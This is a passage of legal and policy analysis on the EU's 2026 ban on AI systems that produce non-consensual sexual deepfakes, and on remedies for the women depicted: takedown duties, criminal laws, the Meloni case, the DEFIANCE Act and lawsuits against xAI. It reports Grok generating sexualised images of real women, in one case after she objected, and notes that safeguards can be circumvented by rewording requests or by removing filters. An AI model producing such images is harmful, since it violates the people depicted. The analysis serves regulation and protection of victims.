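The wording is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation 2026/1744. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Someone who puts a system on the market (a "provider") breaks the rule in either of two situations:

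- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, getting it takes no "significant technical modification", and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A general image generator is therefore illegal only if it meets every part of the second description. "Reproducible" presumably means that people can get the same kind of result again, so a single chance result would not be enough. Developers may still build generators that can draw naked bodies.

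Even an app made for nude pictures of real people can be lawful if everyone shown has consented. Its provider needs a reliable way to collect that consent and to prove it afterwards. A box that the user ticks to say the woman has agreed would hardly qualify, because the consent has to come from her.

### Which safeguards are enough?

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 12 lists eight kinds of measure a provider could take. The list is neither compulsory nor complete. The right-hand column below shows how the report's earlier evidence applies to each measure.

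| Measure | What it means | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Refusal training | Teaching the model to turn down such requests | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Standing instructions to the model and limits on what it returns | Depends on whoever runs the model |
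| Prompt guardrails | Checking each request as it arrives | Depends on whoever runs the model |
| Content classification and filtering | Scoring pictures and blocking the banned ones | Depends on whoever runs the model |
| Usage restrictions | Terms that forbid the abuse | Very hard to enforce |
| Abuse detection | Looking for people who keep trying | The developer no longer sees the requests |
| Notice and action | Taking reports of abuse and acting on them | Can remove a file from a website but not from a computer |

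The measures a provider chooses from this list must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also take account of foreseeable ways to get round them without significant technical modification, such as rewording a refused request. Köver notes that people can get round the blocks at OpenAI and Google, so this requirement matters for the largest companies too.

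The law puts no number on "sufficiently", and the article itself is stricter than the recital, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A regulator could reasonably find OpenAI's published test results adequate, or find them inadequate given the size of the service. The word "demonstrably" may be more useful, because a company that has never measured how often its safeguards fail would find it hard to demonstrate that they work. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a failure rate for sexual edits of real adults' photographs.

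The state-of-the-art requirement also changes as safeguards improve. If one company halves its failure rate with a technique that others could afford, a filter that was good enough last year may no longer be. But the measures only have to be reasonable for each system, so a university group has more leeway than a company with millions of users.

Providers must also correct misuse that they see or that others report to them, but the article sets no deadline. A developer can't recall model weights it has published. Recital 12 softens the duty for open-source releases, because what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributes the system.

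### The narrower rule for users

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who bypasses a lawful generator's safeguards to undress someone in an image breaks it. An illustrator who draws landscapes with an unsafe generator does not, and neither does a person who gets a nude picture by accident.

It's less clear whether the ban covers the man with a grudge against the councillor. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, writes that private individuals are covered. But the rule refers to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so he may fall outside the ban. National criminal law can still apply to him, because the regulation leaves it in place, but governments may not punish the same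 conduct twice.

### Four cases

**A nudifier app** is the easiest case, because its purpose is to undress people. The rule applies to companies outside the EU if people inside it can use their service. Advertising the app differently wouldn't help a company much either. The face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested weren't advertised as nudifiers, but those without safeguards could still be illegal because they foreseeably make the material.

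The ban also covers general-purpose generators and chatbots. Köver explains that it then applies to the part of the system that makes the forbidden content, so a company would not have to withdraw a whole chatbot. Typing a request to a hosted chatbot takes no technical skill, so preventing forbidden images depends almost entirely on the filters. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises companies to prioritise training-data filtering, classifiers on requests and results, and content moderation. A company that hosts its chatbot controls every step, so it has little excuse for leaving any of these out.

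An open-weight editor like the seven that failed AI Forensics' test would seem to meet every condition for an illegal system if a developer offered it today as a finished tool with no safeguards, though two questions make the case harder.

It is unclear whether model weights on their own count as an "AI system". The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Alexandersson notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned practices, but he doubts that sharing bare weights counts in the same way as offering a complete system. A web page with an upload box clearly goes beyond sharing weights, so the person who builds it may face more legal risk than the company that trained the model.

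The other question is whether switching off a supplied filter is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, a separate filter can't be enough for an open-weight editor, because removing it is a foreseeable way to get around the safeguard, and the developer needs to build protection into the weights. If it is, a developer could comply by bundling a checker that anyone can leave out when they run the model. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning counts. It changes the weights themselves, which sounds significant, but it can take less than an hour.

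According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is liable for it. This protects the original developer and suggests a generous reading of "significant". It does little about someone who removes the safeguards on their own computer and never offers the result to anyone.

Someone might take a lawful open-weight model, train an adapter to undress people in images, and upload it. Alexandersson reads the law as making this person a provider, because they have made a system with a forbidden purpose. The developer of the base model would then usually not be responsible. But uploaders often use pseudonyms, and a regulator can't fine them without identifying them.

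The ban is even harder to apply to likeness models. One person may upload an adapter that reproduces a councillor's face, another may upload one that adds nudity, and a third may combine them at home. Each uploader can say that their own file doesn't make the forbidden image, since the face adapter contains nothing sexual and the nudity adapter contains nobody identifiable. The person who combines them may not count as a deployer. The site that hosts both files has the best chance of noticing that they could be combined, but the ban has no separate rule for hosting sites.

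The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. The guidelines need to make clear where sharing a model ends and offering a system begins, and what "significant" means. They don't bind judges, so courts will have the final say on both.

### Why most bikini edits are still allowed

The ban covers realistic pictures in which intimate parts are visible, which Recital 12 lists as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Under the same recital, realistic pictures of a partly nude person fall outside the ban if they show none of these parts and no sexually explicit activity.

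The ban therefore does not cover a fake of a minister in an ordinary bikini, or a picture that removes a Muslim politician's hijab. It probably would not cover most of the pictures of people in bikinis or underwear that Grok posted around the turn of the year either. Some other images from that period may be covered. Transparent clothing that shows the breasts ought to count as exposure, and a court might regard a woman holding a sex toy as taking part in sexually explicit activity.

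X's own block from January went further than the new ban, because it covered revealing clothing as well as nudity. If X allowed images of people in revealing clothing again but kept a reliable filter against nudity, regulators would have no grounds to object under the ban. They could object to much of the private abuse on Grok's separate app and website, because it involves nudity or sexual activity.

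The lawmakers drew the line there on purpose. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council accept that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business, and they justify it as "closely tailored". Recital 12 protects virtual fitting rooms, where a customer sees herself in new clothes. That example doesn't quite support the exclusion, though. A customer who uploads her own photograph has agreed to the result, so requiring consent for swimwear too would not harm the shop.

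Satire is the better reason not to ban every realistic picture of a politician in revealing clothes. A bikini picture can be a joke, like Musk's of himself, and a ban would catch the jokes along with the abuse. It would also force regulators to decide how much bare skin to allow in 27 countries with different customs. But a clear line also means that a female politician can find a hundred fake pictures of herself in a string bikini, none of which breaks the rule.

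The ban's other limits are easier to defend. It doesn't cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Realism depends on how the person looks, not on the setting, so the ban still covers a lifelike nude of a minister on the Moon. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background doesn't count as manipulation, because it exposes nothing new. Doctors may use AI pictures of a patient's body, and in an emergency they may do so without consent.

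### How large can the fines be?

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) gives the ceiling as €35 million or, for a business, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The smaller print is in Luiza's Newsletter's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For most companies the ceiling is the higher of the two figures, but for small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower one. The two figures are equal at a turnover of

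€35 million / 0.07 = €500 million

so the fixed sum is the ceiling for any company below that which isn't small or medium-sized. The companies in the table are invented.

| Company | Turnover | 7% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nudifier firm | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized app maker | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
| Larger company, no longer "medium-sized" | €200 million | €14 million | €35 million |
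| Technology giant | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

Most nudifier firms are small, so the companies whose whole business is the banned product may face the lowest maximum fines. A fine of 7% of turnover would not ruin a firm with low running costs. Losing its app-store listing or its payment processor would be worse. A regulator can also order a system off the market, but that has little effect if the operator is abroad and ignores the order.

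Since the same day, companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 have also had to mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can read. The maximum fine for breaking this rule is lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The marking helps platforms recognise a fake but, like other labels, does little for the woman in it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, made a similar argument on 2 December when she said transparency about such images was nowhere near enough.

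### Who enforces the ban?

Enforcement is split between national authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office handles systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities handle nearly everything else. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has more than 40 new posts for its AI Act tasks, according to a Tagesspiegel figure cited by Köver.

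| Case | Probable enforcer |
|---|---|
| Nudifier app built on someone else's open model | National authority |
| ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Grok, on X or in its own app | AI Office |
| Adapter by a private uploader | National authority, if it can find the uploader |

This division leaves the anonymous and offshore operators to 27 national authorities, some much smaller than Germany's. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system in the Office's remit, the Office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities, and the Commission has set up an online tool for complaints about systems the AI Office supervises.

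The Commission began with the companies that lead people to the apps. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not Hugging Face. It asked the four how they had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women and what they were doing to stop downloads of illegal apps.

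### What this means for X and xAI

In January and February 2026, before the ban, the European Commission, Ofcom (Britain's communications regulator), the British data protection regulator and California's attorney general each opened an investigation into X, xAI or both. They had to rely on older laws, such as the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. Those laws mainly concern how a platform handles risk and illegal content, or how a company uses personal data.

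The new ban covers what Grok makes now, but not the pictures it made in January, before the ban began to apply. For Grok on X, the AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires of X, though it can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

Under recital 32, authorities may use information obtained under the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other law only if the company agrees, which could slow such a case down. Unless X agrees, the AI Office may have to repeat questions about Grok's safeguards that the Commission has already asked under the DSA. The authorities must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

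### Too vague, or too narrow?

Critics disagree about which fault matters more. In a paper that Köver summarises, AlgorithmWatch warned during the negotiations against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. It argued that this would paralyse independent research and hand the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. A university team may well be unsure whether its release is legal when the test uses words like "reasonable" and "adequate", and it may decide not to publish if it can't afford lawyers.

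The text partly addresses this. A developer isn't responsible for significant modifications by others, and the corrections it must make depend on how it releases its work. More precise wording would also have dated quickly. For example, a rule from 2023 might have required the weak safety checker that came with the first Stable Diffusion. Still, uncertainty burdens small developers more than large ones, so the final guidelines should at least describe one open release that would comply and one that would not.

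Shultz and colleagues worry that the ban is too narrow. In their October brief, they asked for it to also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. The ban as adopted doesn't cover gateway sites because they are not AI systems. The group also wants duties for app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars, and liability, modelled on British law, for companies that fail to prevent the abuse.

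That proposal deals with the ban's main practical weakness, which is that a small operator can move its servers and change its name. The operator still needs a domain and a way to take payments. Payment firms can't inspect each customer's software, so they might drop lawful adult businesses to be safe. Requiring them to act only when a regulator notifies them would avoid most of that risk.

### Britain and the United States

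The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) accompanies guidance for British police on new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. As the title indicates, the offences concern people who make or supply nudification tools.

A criminal offence suits the owner of a nudifier app, who knows what the product is for. It suits a careless chatbot company less well, because the company's fault is doing too little, which is what the EU's rule on missing safeguards targets. However, a criminal record may frighten the owner of a small app more than a fine of €140,000. The police face the same practical obstacles as regulators. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, difficulty getting platforms' data and national borders can hinder prosecutions over images made with Grok.

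In the United States, the federal law on intimate images covers their distribution, so rules on the tools have been left to the states. California's Assembly Bill 621, signed in October 2025, makes it easier to sue companies that knowingly help sexualised deepfake services operate. This is close to the duty Shultz and colleagues want for payment firms and web hosts, but it relies on lawsuits rather than the supervision they propose.

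The British government is also looking at images that the EU ban leaves out. On the day the ban took effect, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) invited evidence on AI-altered and other images that people use to degrade women, whether or not the images are intimate. Bikini edits would fit that description, and so might the removal of a hijab. The eight-week call asks how common such abuse is and whether current law covers it. Any new offence would have to distinguish a degrading picture of a politician from a rude joke about her, a problem the EU avoided by listing body parts.

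## What can a woman who has been depicted do in law?

She can demand that a website delete the image, ask the police to pursue whoever spread it and, in some places, sue. How much these options help depends on where she lives. American and British laws give platforms 48 hours to remove a reported fake, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. Most of the countries covered here punish sharing a sexualised deepfake, but few punish making one. It is unclear whether any of these laws reduces the abuse, and the two analyses that looked for an effect disagree. Regulators enforce the EU's ban on nudifying AI systems, so under that law she can only complain and wait for them to act.

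### Getting the image taken down

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare. According to the Federal Trade Commission (2026), platforms must now give people a way to report intimate images published without their consent, and must remove an image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for what their users post, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The duty covers both real and synthetic images.

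A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), so ignoring 100 valid requests could cost it $5.3 million. The woman can't sue the platform under the Act. She can report it on the FTC's website, but she depends on the agency to take up her complaint.

A 48-hour deadline is short by regulatory standards, but it can be too long for a politician during an election campaign. If someone posts a fake of a candidate on the Thursday before a Sunday election and she reports it at noon on Friday, the platform can leave it up until noon on polling day. The duty to remove identical copies doesn't clearly cover a cropped or recoloured version, which she may have to report separately.

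Shultz and colleagues report that Britain has adopted the same deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act requires websites that host other people's content to accept reports of illegal material and act on them, but it sets no deadline. Its strictest duty, to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence, applies only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The 200 sites that Shultz and colleagues searched are small and often outside the EU.

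A fixed deadline would help most on mainstream platforms, which already answer complaints, because an anonymous site abroad can ignore a 48-hour rule as easily as a vague one. National criminal law also matters, because once a country makes this content illegal, the EU duty to deal with reports of it applies to services of every size (Podgoršek, *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*).

A woman who is identifiable in a sexualised deepfake can also demand its erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it uses her personal data without any lawful basis. Shultz and colleagues argue that the rule is clear but that enforcement fails. The woman has to find the image and complain, the operators are often anonymous, and each erasure covers only one person and one web address.

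Unlike the 48-hour rules, the GDPR can also cover the gateway pages that link to nudifier apps. These pages contain no intimate image, so she cannot report them under a law about intimate images. Shultz and colleagues consider them unlawful under the GDPR because they combine her biography, photographs and social media links without a legal basis.

### Punishing whoever made or shared it

The table shows what the main criminal laws cover.

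| Law | Making the image | Sharing it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, October 2025 | No | Yes | The fake must be capable of deceiving people |
| France, 2024 | No | Yes | Someone other than the maker must see it |
| Australia (federal), 2024 | Only as an aggravating factor | Yes | Someone must send or publish it |
| England and Wales | Yes, and asking someone else to make it | Yes | The police have to identify the maker |
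| United States (federal), May 2025 | No | Yes | The publication must cause harm or be meant to |
| Germany, draft | Yes | Yes | Not yet law |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Only if the maker then publishes it | Yes | Serious harm must be likely |

If the man with a grudge against the councillor makes a fake nude of her and keeps it on his phone, the police can charge him under English law but not under French or Italian law. The EU's new ban on AI systems may not apply to him, because it probably excludes personal use. Not punishing him is defensible if the wrong lies only in other people seeing the image, but hard to defend on the view, described earlier, that making it without her permission already wrongs her.

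The EU directive will bring national laws closer together, but only to a modest standard. It requires member states to criminalise several forms of online abuse by June 2027. Its deepfake offence covers images that make a person appear to engage in sexually explicit activity, so it may not cover one that shows her naked but not in a sexual act. The offence also applies only if the maker makes the image accessible to the public, and it is unclear whether sharing it in a small private chat group counts. Member states may go further, as Germany's draft law does.

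Döll (2024), in *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women's role in the EU*, reports that the requirement of serious harm can be difficult to meet. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Döll that no woman should have to prove serious harm, since having such an image in circulation is harm in itself. The requirement suits politicians especially badly, because a minister who laughs off a fake in public to deny her attackers a victory gives the defence an argument that she wasn't badly hurt.

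Italian law also makes most cases depend on the victim's own complaint, but prosecutors can act without one when a public authority is attacked because of the office she holds. That could spare a minister from having to start a case, though a journalist would still have to complain. In a September audit, Shultz criticises the Italian offence for targeting the person who spreads the image but not the tools.

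Few women file a complaint. According to Podgoršek, only 2.4% of women in Germany affected by digital violence report it. A quarter did in the UN Women survey, but its participants were far from typical. Podgoršek also notes that Germany's legal right to counselling for victims won't take effect until 2032.

### What Giorgia Meloni's case took

In April 2020 Meloni, then an opposition member of parliament, reported pornographic videos in which someone had put her face on the bodies of actresses. The videos stayed on an American site for several months and drew millions of views, according to ANSA (2024). Police traced the account through a username and an internet address, searched a house in Sassari, Sardinia, and seized the phones of a father and son.

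In the Giorgia Meloni deepfake case, the father accepted probation and avoided a trial, while the son is on trial for defamation. *Deepfake hot con il volto di Giorgia Meloni* (Caputo, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the prosecutor asked for a two-month prison sentence, and that the judge will give a verdict in January 2027. The charge is defamation because Italy's deepfake offence, which carries one to five years in prison, didn't exist in 2020 and can't apply to earlier acts.

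Meloni is also claiming compensation within the criminal trial, as Italian law allows. She first asked for €100,000 and is now asking for €150,000, which she has promised to donate to efforts against violence towards women. When she testified by video link, she said she had filed the complaint to set an example, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Hard video with Giorgia Meloni's face*.

Meloni's case is a discouraging example. The suspect lived in Italy, used a traceable connection and had targeted a woman who became prime minister, yet a first verdict will have taken six years and nine months. A local councillor whose abuser used a privacy tool or lived abroad would probably never see a trial. The prosecutor did recognise harm beyond Meloni herself, arguing that the videos damaged her credibility and amounted to an attempt to delegitimise her politically.

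### Money and court orders

A woman in the United States whose real intimate photographs are published without her consent has had a federal right to sue since 2022. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to sexually explicit deepfakes. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives has not voted on it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, she could sue anyone who knowingly

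- made the image,
- shared it,
- asked for it and received it, or
- kept it intending to share it.

She would have to show that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. A court could let her sue under a pseudonym and order the defendant to delete the image. She would have ten years to sue after discovering the image, which matters because many women don't learn of a fake until long after someone made it.

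Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a success before a possible presidential run in 2028, so the delay may have little to do with the bill's contents. Ocasio-Cortez is herself among the women Grok users have targeted. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, says on its campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill's supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before it breaks in December.

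Even if the bill passes, it will be most useful against a defendant who can be identified and can pay damages. A court could award a woman $150,000 against a teenager with an anonymous account, but she couldn't collect it.

In Australia, a regulator can bring the case instead. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexualised deepfakes of prominent Australian women. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had taken him to court, so the women didn't have to fund a lawsuit. However, a civil penalty goes to the state, not to them. That may be a fair exchange for a woman who mainly wants the abuse to stop, but it doesn't cover any income she lost or security she paid for because of a fake.

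Suing the company that runs the generator gives a woman an identifiable defendant who can pay. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

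Other women have brought a proposed class action against xAI in California. In July a federal judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Both rulings are procedural and don't settle whether a company is liable for what its generator makes. American websites are usually not liable for what their users post, but that defence is harder to use here because Grok produced the pictures itself.

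### Does a politician have to put up with more?

Courts in democracies expect politicians to tolerate harsher criticism than private people, because voters need to be able to attack those who govern them. In the United States, a public official who sues for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 and later extended it to other public figures.

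The rule is less of an obstacle in a suit against the maker of a deepfake, who knows that it is fake. It protects people who share the image believing it to be real. A label is a bigger obstacle, because defamation concerns false claims of fact and a picture marked "AI-generated" is not presented as fact. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody describing him having sex with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Someone who labels a deepfake of a senator could cite that case.

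Italy's offence covers only fakes that could mislead people about whether they are genuine, so a clear label might put a fake nude outside it. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a label would be no defence because the wrong depends on consent instead of deception. In June 2026, after a fake picture of her in lingerie had spread online, Meloni called for compulsory labels on AI-made images, according to Adnkronos' *Meloni mezza nuda sul letto?* (2026). Labels would stop people from criticising her for a photograph she never posed for, but they could also help makers of more explicit fakes avoid liability under Italy's offence.

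The other fear is that rules against fake nudes will remove lawful criticism. The American removal rule gives platforms a strong reason to delete whatever anyone reports. Suppose a platform thinks there is a chance p that a reported picture is covered, and keeping the post is worth v dollars to it. Looking only at the money, it will delete the post whenever

p × $53,088 > v

If a post is worth a dollar to a platform, the platform would delete it whenever the chance of incurring the full penalty for leaving it up is above about 0.002%. Real platforms won't calculate this so strictly, and the FTC is unlikely to seek the full penalty over an honest mistake. Still, the Act protects platforms that delete lawful posts in good faith, and it gives the person who posted no formal right to contest the removal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated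 worse online than he was.

The usual reply is that a realistic fake nude adds nothing to political debate and can drive the woman it depicts out of it. Anyone who thinks a minister is corrupt or incompetent can say so in words, draw her as a pig, or make a deepfake of her with her clothes on. This argument is convincing for nearly everything the parliamentary audits found.

Some nude deepfakes are political satire. In July 2025 the cartoon *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic deepfake of Trump undressing in a desert. It mocked a president who was pressuring broadcasters, and many viewers saw the nudity as part of its point about vanity and power. The criminal offence in the US Take It Down Act excludes depictions that are a matter of public concern, which should protect the programme's makers. The Act's removal rule has no such exception, so a platform that received a valid complaint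 about a clip would have a strong reason to delete it.

A right to contest the removal would deal with most of this risk. The platform could take the image down at once and restore it later if a human reviewer found it to be lawful satire. A few days' delay would harm the satirist less than leaving the image up during a review could harm the woman, who may lose an election because of it.

Challenges to laws on the tools raise a similar question. xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against providing nudification tools. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to the company and the apps, argues that the law isn't narrowly tailored to its target, as American courts often require of restrictions on speech. In September the judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues. He noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to *Musk’s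 company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). This early decision doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

Many fakes of politicians are too mild to break any of these rules. Later that month, a picture of Matilde Siracusano, a junior minister, with an artificially deepened neckline caused a row in Italy. The politician Roberto Vannacci had to answer accusations about it and called them insubstantial, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Vannacci e la foto con la scollatura fake modificata con l'AI* (2026). The picture is sexist, but it shows no intimate parts, and a law broad enough to punish it would have the same problem with satire as a ban on bikini pictures. Party discipline and public criticism are better responses to such pictures than police action.

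Public figures also face a prejudice that does not come from the law. Podgoršek describes an experiment in which people judged sexualised deepfakes more leniently when the person shown was well known. If police officers and jurors share that attitude, the same law may help a politician less than it would help a private citizen.

### Do legislators fare better where the law is explicit?

Shultz has published two analyses of this question, and they point in different directions.

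| | Blog post for the European Digital Media Observatory | September 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | About 2,200 | 5,872 |
| Countries | Eight democracies | All 27 EU members |
| Sites searched | About two dozen | 160 |
| Status | Preliminary | Published in full |
| Statistical model | Not described | Logistic regression with correction for rare outcomes |
| Exposure where explicit laws exist | "Meaningfully" lower | Not lower |

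In the blog post, Shultz calls the difference a sign of a mild deterrent effect. The audit deserves more weight because it covers more countries and sites and accounts for each member's age, seniority and politics. But neither can show much about deterrence, because a law applies to a whole country. However many legislators the researchers search for, the blog post compares only eight countries and the audit 27. With eight, one country with unusually many fakes can decide the result.

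A mild effect could also exist without the audit detecting it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the roughly 1,890 women lived in countries with deepfake laws and that exposure was the same in both halves, at 69 women out of 945. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio would be

√(1/69 + 1/876 + 1/69 + 1/876) ≈ 0.177

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 1.41. The data would be compatible with laws that cut the odds of exposure by more than a quarter, and with laws that did nothing. Differences between countries would widen the interval further.

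Three other things could hide an effect of these laws. Countries may pass them because they have a serious problem, which would make the laws look useless or even harmful. Italy's offence was only nine months old when the audit ran, and the audit counts leftover search records that may be older. The abuser may also live in a country without such a law, where he can post a fake of an Italian senator and face little risk.

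Shultz attributes the audit's result to weak enforcement rather than bad policy. That is plausible, given how few women complain and how long Meloni's case has taken. But the audit didn't measure prosecutions, and its numbers would be the same whether the law went unenforced or couldn't deter anyone.

The EU directive makes a better test possible. Governments will change their laws at different times up to the June 2027 deadline, so researchers could repeat the audit before and after each change, counting only new images, and compare the results with those from countries that hadn't yet acted. They should start soon, because they can't take the "before" measurement once a law has changed.

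### Seizing a whole site

Taking down a site removes every fake on it, including fakes of women who don't know about them. Nobody has to complain about each image or prove who made it. When New York prosecutors seized eight sites, they ended the exposure of 19 of the 147 members in the September audit (13%). By comparison, Meloni's complaint has so far brought one man to trial.

Seizure has limits too. Operators can open under a new name, and users who saved the images can post them again.

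Search results can also outlast the sites. Shultz tested this after CFAKE, a prolific site, was seized in June 2026. More than a month later, Google searches for the names of members of national parliaments still returned 47 records from it. In late September, nearly four months after the seizure, Shultz and colleagues still found CFAKE results for ten members of the European Parliament, and results from the sites seized in New York, also for ten members.

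The links no longer lead to an image, so they do less harm than a fake that is still online. But a voter or an employer who searches for the woman's name still sees it next to the name of a pornographic site, and may think she appeared in pornography. She would have to know about each result and ask Google to remove it.

Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines automatically drop every result from a site once authorities have seized it. Free-speech objections to removing images carry little weight here, since the pages are already gone. The rule would also be easy to administer, because the authorities know which addresses they have seized and could send search engines the list the same day.
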